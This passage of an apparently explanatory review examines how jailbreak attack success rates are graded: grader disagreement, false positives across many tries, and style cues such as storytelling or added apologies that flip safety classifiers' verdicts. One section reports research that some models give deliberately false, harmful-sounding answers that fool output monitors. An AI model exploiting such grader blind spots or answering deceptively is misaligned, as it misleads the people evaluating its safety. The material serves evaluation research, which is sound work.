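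A larger comparison, in *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), gives a better idea of how far good graders differ. Bin Safi collected 900 responses from each of two target models to attacks. Eight graders, using the same written definitions, classed each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table gives the share of responses that each grader classed as compliance.

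| Grader | Target: Qwen2.5-7B | Target: Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The top three graders classified most of the compliant responses as "evasion", especially when a harmful answer took the form of a story or a historical account. The definition of evasion mentions fiction and disclaimers, so Bin Safi suspects that these graders judged style rather than content. The study didn't test a simple yes-or-no question, which might have avoided the problem.

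Without those three, the highest rate is about twice the lowest for the first target and 2.7 times the lowest for the second. Bin Safi's small human check suggests that the higher figures are closer to the truth. After reweighting, people classed 27% and 28% of responses as compliant, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 16.5% and 14.9% of the same items as compliant. But the effective sample sizes were only 59 and 33.

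A grader that missed the same share of harm everywhere would at least rank attacks correctly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found no such consistency in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests per model, and graded the results with a keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preference pairs, and Qwen3-30B using StrongREJECT's instructions. These are three of the attacks:

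| Type of attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the prompted model. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help, so the keyword rule was wrong to count them as successes. The other two attacks have no human labels, so it is unknown whether the classifier missed harmful responses or the prompted model flagged harmless ones. The three procedures also differed in how they chose among several responses to one request, which accounts for an unknown part of the gaps between their results.

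### What an agreement rate can hide

Researchers often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people or with a stronger model. In Bin Safi's second set, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of responses but found no cases of compliance. Gemini had classed 644 of the 900 responses as refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it on 72%. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of responses in each class, which takes little effort and would have shown immediately that Llama found no compliance.

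A grader can agree with a person on most responses and still give a different rate of unsafe responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks, had a person check a grader's labels on 855 responses. The two agreed on 95% of them, but of the 114 responses the grader flagged as unsafe, the person considered only 79 unsafe. The unsafe rate was 13.3% by the grader's labels and 9.7% by the person's.

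Chance-corrected measures such as kappa partly correct for the high agreement a grader can get by giving nearly every answer the same verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers to requests for financial and similar advice into five languages and graded every version. One grader, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. It called nearly everything safe, so the high percentage is little evidence of how it would grade an unsafe answer.

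A grader's agreement with people on one target model's responses may not carry over to another's. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 93% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses but only 77% of DeepSeek-7B's. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.15 for DeepSeek-7B.

### A test in which graders did little better than chance

The most pessimistic results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), who collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. One attack sent the plain request many times, and another had a second model rewrite it. Two searched for text to add to the request, one of them guided by a grader's scores. The fifth, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 slightly altered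 versions of the request and kept the response a grader rated most harmful.

A StrongREJECT classifier then scored all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

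The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts appear to be right. According to the paper, the number of responses falls with each step up the scale, so levels 3 to 5 can't contain more than three fifths of the total, which rules out 78%. The StrongREJECT classifier was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged.

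Schwinn and colleagues next tested the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of attack and target. The graders' average accuracy was a little over 50% (the paper gives both 53% and 57% as the baseline). On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

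Combining graders didn't solve the problem. The average of the four scores had no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *MT-JailBench* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if three graders all agreed. This lowered the success rates, most of all for attacks that their creators had evaluated with lenient graders. Requiring unanimity removes false alarms that the graders don't all share, but it also rejects any successful attack that even one grader misses.

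In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR). When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had judged harmful, Best-of-N dropped to last place. The correction is rough, but Best-of-N fell because it samples many responses to each request, which gives the grader many chances to flag a harmless one. Suppose 20 of 10,000 responses to a request are harmful, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It will flag 18 harmful responses and about 100 harmless ones. If none were harmful, it would still flag about 100, and the request would count as a successful attack.

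The same study followed several attacks as they searched for better wording. People did not rate responses from late in the search as more harmful than early ones. But only flagged responses had labels, so an attack could still have been producing harmful responses more often, even if the typical flagged response was no worse.

### Why graders can be 90% accurate elsewhere

Graders were right about half the time in one study and nine times in ten in another. Most of the difference probably comes from which responses people labelled.

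In an invented set of 1,000 responses, 200 are harmful, and two graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The first grader flags 180 harmful responses and 80 harmless ones, and people label only those 260. If the second grader's mistakes are independent of the first's, it will also be 90% accurate on these 260. But if it repeats 60 of the 80 false alarms and catches 171 of the 180 harmful responses, its specificity within this group is 25% and its sensitivity is 95%. Its accuracy is then 60% on a sample of the group with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, though it can still be 90% accurate over all 1,000.

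Selecting flagged responses removes the plain refusals, which nearly every grader gets right, and raises the proportion of the first grader's false alarms. Balancing the classes then removes the advantage a grader gets from rarely flagging responses when most are harmless. Accuracy near 50% on such a sample is good evidence that graders make many of the same mistakes. It doesn't support Schwinn and colleagues' broader statement that graders do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations, because most evaluations also include the easy cases.

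Other studies fit this explanation fairly well. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many responses on which automatic graders had disagreed. Two human raters found only 132 of the 240 responses clear enough to call harmful or safe. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those (78%) and Llama Guard on 102, so both graders fall between the two extremes.

Mu's second set contains no refusals, but JADES, StrongREJECT and the JailbreakBench grader were each right on more than 85% of it, so removing refusals is not enough to produce the collapse. Selecting responses that another grader had flagged seems to matter more, though the two studies also used different attacks, target models and graders.

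Some of the Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard verdicts counted as errors may be correct under those graders' own definitions. Both apply their makers' lists of hazards, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' annotators judged whether the model complied, even if its answer would fail in practice.

The result still matters when an attack tries thousands of versions and needs only one flagged response, because the ASR then depends almost entirely on the kind of response in this sample. A researcher can learn very little about such an attack from a validation score of 90% on ordinary responses.

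### Keeping only what is easy to grade

Schwinn and colleagues released two test sets. One of them, *ReliableBench*, contains the 41 of their 100 requests on which the graders were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, that corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.40, still only half the HarmBench classifier's score on Gao's set.

Part of the gain would have appeared even if all the requests had been equally hard. The balanced sample has about 27 responses per request. If the graders all made the same mistakes, measured accuracy would vary by about 10 percentage points between requests by chance alone, and picking the top 41 of 100 would raise the average by about 9 points. The graders' mistakes overlap only partly, so the true effect of this selection is probably smaller. New labels for the same 41 requests would show how much of the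 gain remains.

Filtering also changes what the ASR measures. Grading accuracy differed between types of harm, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that evaluations may favour harms that are easy to recognise. Suppose a model complies with 10% of the 41 easily graded requests and 60% of the other 59. Its ASR is 10% on the filtered set and 39.5% on the full one. A developer who trained against the filtered set would have no reason to work on the requests where the model is weakest.

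The filtered set is reasonable for a quick comparison that no person will check. The hard requests should stay in when the results will support a claim about how safe a model is, and people should grade at least a sample of the responses to them.

*JudgeStressTest* does the opposite, collecting 971 responses that at most one of the four graders labelled correctly. Graders tend to fail on the same responses. When three of them were all wrong about a response, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%. The set is therefore useful for finding errors that graders share, but its scores can mislead. Because Schwinn and colleagues chose only responses that at most one grader got right, the four original graders can't average more than 25% on it. A new grader that guessed at random would score about 50% and appear much better.

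### Sensitivity to style

If graders respond to style, a model can change its attack success rate without changing what it tells an attacker. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether style affects graders, using 100 responses, half of them harmful. Another model rewrote each response in three styles while keeping its meaning. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the graders' verdicts and agreed with the original labels for 99% to 100% of them.

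Bullet points made little difference, but a storytelling style did.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories. Together, the two changes would lower its measured ASR from 55% to 39%, while the true ASR stays at 50%. Each percentage in the table is based on only 50 responses, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five responses and is easier to dismiss than the HarmBench result.

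Apologies are a more obvious cue, since models usually apologise when they refuse. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested their effect on 11 models that compared pairs of responses and chose the safer one. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and eight other models preferred it by 39 to 83 points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

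The effect was smaller when the models compared responses from two different sources, as they would in practice. Adding an apology to all of one source's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. These results are preferences between two responses, so they don't translate directly into an attack success rate. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

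Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with panels than Schwinn and colleagues did. Their best panel combined three models, chosen partly for their opposite biases. It was much less sensitive than most single models, though it still reacted to apologies and to order. Choosing models this way requires knowing their biases beforehand, and it can't correct a mistake that all the available models make.

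Gao measured how added harmless text affects ordinary grading. Gao took harmful responses that each grader had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, without changing the harmful text.

| Grader | Verdict flipped by an added refusal | Verdict flipped by at least one of four additions |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 83% |
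| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 100% |

The last two rows are based on 47 and 16 responses. Two annotators checked 80 of the flipped responses. They disagreed on five, but after resolving those disagreements they still judged all 80 harmful. In two of the five, the added refusal had misled one of the annotators too.

The HarmBench classifier's resistance has limits, since an attack that used its published weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts in Gao's study. Eiras and colleagues found that WildGuard, the most accurate of their four graders on unaltered text, missed every harmful response after certain harmless additions. Accuracy on ordinary responses evidently doesn't predict accuracy on altered ones. This matters most for a defence that changes how a model writes, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to apologise before complying.

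### What developers and testers disclose about their graders

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests leading models, published unusually full figures for its grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The grader uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and a response must pass all three tests. To check the grader, team members labelled 600 attempted attacks. Two of them independently labelled a fifth of the sample, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80.

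The grader agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of the attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Given these rates, the sample must have contained about 245 successful attacks, of which the grader missed 58. The agreement rate may be slightly too high because the team re-examined only the cases where the grader and the first human label differed, so any errors they shared went uncorrected.

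Publishing the grader's errors separately lets readers estimate how they affect the results. Timm and colleagues call an attack "universal" in a field if it succeeds on more than 75% of that field's harmful goals. In biology, the grader missed 33% of successful attacks. If it missed them at random, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses probably cluster on borderline responses, so a very effective attack may well score higher. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11.4% of successful attacks.

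Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect their comparison between models. The miss rates for the two models with many successful attacks were close, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. But the leaderboard also ranks newer models, including Grok 4.5, whose responses the check didn't cover.

Developers report their own safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Small differences between low rates like these are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the first model's harmless responses and 1% of the second's, the measured rates will be 1.4%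 and 1.9%. The second model's rate would seem about a third higher, though the true rates are equal.

To rule this out, a reader needs the grader's specificity for each model, measured on responses like those in the test. To estimate a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point, a developer would need about 1,500 responses per model that people have labeled harmless. It would also help to know whether the grader belongs to the same family as the model it grades, since related models may have the same blind spots.

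## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and they found published comparisons that fail one or both. One attack can look stronger than another only because it had more tries, or because the grader makes more mistakes on the responses that attack produces.

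### What a success rate estimates

Suppose one attack scores 65% and another 40%. These scores describe what happened in the test, but calling the first attack better is a claim about requests and responses that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part.

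What an attack success rate estimates depends on the ideal rule for success, the population of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. It also depends on how several tries at one request combine into a single verdict. If two studies differ on any of these, their attack success rates may estimate different things.

Following the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trained the newer version of a model on a benchmark, that benchmark is useless for comparing it with the older version. Different procedures can still produce comparable results. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different tools for English and French, but the results can be compared if both tools apply the same definition.

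### One try against many

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one a scoring model rated most harmful, while the older attack used only one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would give the older attack 392 tries too.

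They then reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. With one response per request, the 13B model's ASR stayed near 20% at almost every setting. When they counted a request as a success if any of the 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings became more random.

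An invented example shows how both can be true. With little randomness, 20 out of 100 requests might always get a harmful answer and the other 80 never get one. The ASR is then 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. With more randomness, every request might get a harmful answer a fifth of the time. The ASR is then still 20% for one try but almost 100% for 49. The real shift was less extreme, and on the smaller 7B model the one-try ASR also rose with randomness.

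Extra tries may explain much of the apparent success of some elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best attack reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%.

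The 83% is probably too high, though, because this part of their argument assumes a perfect grader. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each, at a more ordinary setting. A classifier released by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, gave an ASR of 80%. Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions gave 50%, and one author's informal reading gave about 42%. Even 42% is a large increase from the 0% that all three of their graders had given for a single try.

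The number of tries allowed can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while a fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five searches to one. There were also no repeat runs. Neither ranking is wrong in principle, because real attackers differ in how many tries they can make, and a curve of success against the number of tries would show both rankings.

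ASR also depends on how a study combines results from different attack wordings. Suppose an attacker has three wordings, and each works on a different third of the requests. The best single wording has an ASR of 33%, but if a request counts as a success when any wording works, the ASR is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that use the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

### False positives over many tries

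Grader mistakes accumulate over tries in the same way as real successes. If the target model never produces anything harmful, the grader wrongly flags a share f of its responses, and these mistakes are independent, then the chance that a request counts as a success within N tries is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| Tries per request | ASR if f = 0.1% | ASR if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
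| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% |

A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be excellent by the standards of the published checks, yet with that grader a perfectly safe model would have a measured attack success rate of 63% after 1,000 tries. This is why Beyer and colleagues want papers to separate one-try from many-try attacks and to account for the grader's false positives in many-try results.

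In practice, a grader's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some requests produce more confusing responses than others. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of the responses to one request in 20 and none of the others. Its average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries per request the ASR is only 5%. A researcher therefore can't predict how much false positives inflate the ASR from the average rate alone.

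A rare mistake by the grader can produce the same ASR as a rare failure by the model. With a perfect grader, a model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 tries would also score 63%, and that would be a serious problem if the request were dangerous enough. Someone has to read the flagged responses to tell the two cases apart.

Having a person check the first flagged response to each request, and resuming the attack if that response is harmless, is much easier than validating the grader beforehand. To keep the false ASR below 5% at 1,000 independent tries, the grader could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 20,000. Showing that it meets this standard would take roughly 60,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

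### Attacks that use the grader's score

In repeated sampling, each try has the same chance of a false positive. That chance can rise during an attack that uses the grader's score to decide what to try next, because keeping whatever raises the score can move the attack towards responses that the grader misjudges. Suppose the false-positive rate starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 tries. After 500 tries, a harmless model would have an ASR of about 96%, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

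Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one grader to guide the attack and another to judge the result. They disclose that Qwen3-30B did both for one attack in their own study. The overlap gave that attack no obvious advantage, since it ranked sixth of eight under Qwen3-30B and second under the separate classifier. But the search was limited to nine responses per request, so the attack had little opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes.

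A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Huang and colleagues chose responses with a scoring model trained in the same way as the final grader, on different examples from the same source. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gave an ASR only modestly lower than using the final grader to choose the responses. The two models may have agreed because the responses were harmful, or because both models made the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found shared errors among graders, which makes the second explanation plausible.

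### Compliance or useful harm

Two studies that use the same requests and the same number of tries can still measure different things if one counts any attempt to comply as a success and the other counts only useful harmful content. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how large the difference can be. One team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into a rare language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the model didn't refuse, but its responses were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help an attacker.

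They then had people rate 1,361 responses to 17 attacks, with five raters per response and scores from 0 (no success) to 1 (full success). The table compares four graders with these ratings. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

| Grader | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation |
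|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's prompted grader | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The keyword rule tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from human raters, partly because it measures refusal, while the raters judged how far an attack had succeeded. StrongREJECT measures something closer to what the raters judged.

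Souly and colleagues found that most earlier graders gave inflated scores because they rated poor answers highly. An attack that stops a model from refusing often makes its answers worse too. The team applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, so that any drop in its scores had to come from lost ability rather than refusal. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. Those attacks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less ability under the same attacks.

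Both criteria are reasonable, since compliance shows whether safety training prevented the model from answering, and usefulness shows what an attacker would gain. But usefulness also depends on the model's knowledge. A small model with no safety training might comply with every request and give almost no useful answers, so its ASR could be 100% by compliance and close to 0% by usefulness. A more capable model can therefore score higher on usefulness even if its safety training is equally good.

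Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mean StrongREJECT score isn't the share of attacks that succeed. A mean of 0.5 could come from half the responses scoring 1 and half scoring 0, or from every response scoring 0.5. If the threshold for success is set just above 0.5, half the responses pass in the first case and none pass in the second.

### Harmful-sounding answers that don't work

StrongREJECT's instructions tell the grader to choose the higher score when it is unsure how specific or convincing a response is, but a convincing response can still be false. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These responses fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested.

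Answers that give false instructions can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, one model refuses 90 and gives working instructions for 10. Another refuses 40, gives false instructions for 55 and gives working ones for 5. A grader that can't spot the false instructions reports attack success rates of 10% and 60%, although the second model gave half as many working answers. The 60% may be correct if the grading rule counts any apparent attempt to comply as a success.

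Panfilov and colleagues found that models' tendency to give false answers to harmful requests varies unpredictably, even within one model family, and that more capable models are better at it. A rise in attack success rate from one version to the next could therefore reflect more false answers rather than weaker safeguards. The researchers could reliably detect the false answers with probes on the models' activations, but outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations.

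Counting all false answers as safe would be a mistake, because wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure can injure the person who follows them, and an expert may be able to correct a small error. Reporting working instructions, false instructions and refusals separately is most informative, but someone with the relevant expertise would have to check the answers.

### Requests that aren't harmful

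The harmless question about adult dating apps mentioned earlier is one of the 160 requests used in the comparison of 17 attacks, and Chouldechova and colleagues found many more like it in that set. Even with no attack, the original study reported ASRs between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, and as high as 94% in some categories.

The ten requests about political activities were checked against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many begin with "can you", so a model could reasonably read them as questions about its abilities. When one request asked whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 replied by asking for more details. The original study had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but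 the rate can't exceed 10% if only the clear violation counts.

When a dataset includes harmless requests, comparing attack success rates favours models that refuse too much. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. One model answers all 30, plus 5 of the 70 harmful ones, so its attack success rate is 35%. Another answers only 5 of the harmless requests but 15 of the harmful ones, so its rate is 20%. The second model looks safer, although it complied with three times as many harmful requests.

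Developers also prohibit different content. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and that not every developer would consider those questions harmful. A model that answers one may be doing what its developer intended. They suggest restricting test sets to content that most or all developers prohibit, which makes comparisons fairer but leaves out the disputed cases.

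Comparisons between types of harm have a related weakness. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech might mean that the model is weaker there, or just that the adult-content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningful if both sets of requests represent what people actually send to the model. The two rates then reflect how often each kind of failure happens in use.

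### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Even with the same requests, criterion and number of tries, a grader can put two attacks in the wrong order. For one response per request, if the true ASR is α, the expected measured ASR is

sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Take two attacks, A and B, and a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses from both but raises more false alarms on B's.

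| Per 100 responses | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful and flagged (90%) | 18 | 13.5 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4 | 17 |
| **Reported ASR** | **22%** | **30.5%** |

Attack A is better, but B has a much higher reported attack success rate (ASR). The reported ranking flips once the grader's false-positive rate on B's responses exceeds 10%, twice its rate on A's. If the grader had the same error rates on both, the gap between the reported ASRs would be the true gap multiplied by Youden's J. For any grader better than chance, the gap would shrink but the order would stay correct on average.

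Equal grader accuracy isn't enough to make two attack success rates (ASRs) comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true ASR of 50% and the grader is right on 80% of the responses from each, but the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A single accuracy figure would not reveal this difference, so they recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model or attack.

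Changing the grader can reverse which model has the higher attack success rate. In one set of attack results, a rule-based grader gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a prompted language model gave 64% and 36%. At least one grader must have treated the two models differently, but we can't tell which ranking is right without human labels.

A comparison by OpenAI includes human labels. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed its StrongREJECT results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading some of the numbers off a chart.

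| Labels from | ASR, o1 | ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader | 12.5% | 21.1% | 0.004 |
| People | 8% | 10% | 0.38 |

If the human labels were correct and the grader missed no harmful responses, the grader wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's harmless responses and 12% of Claude's. Its errors would then explain most of the apparent difference between the models. The human labels don't show that the two models are equally robust, since a test with 313 requests could easily miss a gap of two percentage points. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's broader conclusion still holds because larger internal tests also support it.

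A grader's error rate often differs between target models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that its grader's false-positive rate depended on the target model. One common false positive, especially with Google's Gemini models, was a response that only asked the user a clarifying question.

Beyer and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT classifier grade about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The StrongREJECT classifier consistently gave lower attack success rates, but the gap varied widely, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so readers can't convert one classifier's rate into the other's by subtracting a fixed amount. StrongREJECT has the stricter definition of success, and the classifiers could both be right by their own definitions. The gap therefore doesn't quite show, as Beyer and colleagues infer, that at least one classifier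 must often disagree with people.

### Defences that change how a model writes

Developers usually test a defence by comparing the ASR before and after they apply it. This works only if the grader is equally accurate on both sets of responses, and a defence that changes the model's style can change the grader's accuracy. For example, a defence that produced the storytelling style described earlier would lower the ASR measured with the HarmBench classifier without reducing harm.

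Grader errors can also make a defence look less effective than it is. Circuit breakers often make a model produce garbled text, and Beyer and colleagues note that an earlier study found more false positives on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary ones. Suppose a defence cuts the true ASR from 30% to 5% while the grader's false-positive rate rises from 2% to 10%. If sensitivity stays at 90%, the measured ASR falls from 28.4% to 14%, a drop of about half, although the true ASR fell by five sixths.

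*Training with Honeypots* deliberately weakens the link between a model's score and the harm its answers can do. It trains the model so that, when its safeguards fail, it tends to produce answers of little practical value. Graders often flag these answers as harmful, so an ASR based on such a grader would show little or no improvement, even if the defence worked as intended. The developer would need to measure how useful the answers are, and StrongREJECT's questions about style and detail may not be enough.

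Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check about 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand. That is enough to catch a serious failure, such as a grader that flags most garbled text, but too few to compare attacks with similar success rates. If the grader wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%, which includes the 10% at which the ranking of attacks A and B reverses.

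## Can a reported attack success rate be corrected for grader error?

An evaluator can correct a reported attack success rate (ASR) if they know the grader's false positive and false negative rates on the responses in question. The arithmetic is simple, but measuring those rates requires human labels. When the grader is weak or the model is robust, the share of human-labeled responses that are harmful is often a better estimate of the ASR than the corrected figure.

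### Working back from the reported rate

The correction starts from the relation already used to compare attacks A and B, for one response per request:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed it for language models used as graders. The estimator subtracts the false alarms that a perfectly safe model would produce from the reported attack success rate, then divides by Youden's J.

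Two of the small models that Gao tested as graders illustrate the correction. Phi-3.5-mini had a sensitivity of 0.648 and a specificity of 0.874, and its reported rate was 36.2%. The corrected rate is 0.236/0.522, or about 45%. Qwen2.5-7B had a sensitivity of 0.174 and a specificity of 0.991, and its reported rate was 8.4%. The corrected rate is 0.075/0.165, also about 45%. People had labelled 45% of the responses harmful. The corrected rates had to match that figure because the error rates were calculated from the same responses, so the match confirms only the algebra.

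The error rates are estimates, and small errors in them can noticeably change the corrected rate. If Qwen2.5-7B's specificity were 0.981 instead of 0.991, its corrected rate would be 42%, more than three points lower. The same change in Phi-3.5-mini's specificity would lower its corrected rate by only about one point. In general, an error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about (1 − true rate)/J times the size of the error. An error of 0.01 is easy to make with a sample of this size. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 3 of 326 harmless responses, which gives a 95% interval for its false-positive rate of 0.3% to 2.7%. That range alone allows corrected rates from 39% to 47%.

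An error of one percentage point is larger relative to the success rate when few attacks succeed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), people labelled 48 of 1,040 responses to one attack as successes, a rate of 4.6%. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 other responses, which gave a rate of 6.3%. Its J was an excellent 0.92, but misjudging its specificity by 0.01 would give a corrected rate of 3.6% or 5.6% instead of 4.6%.

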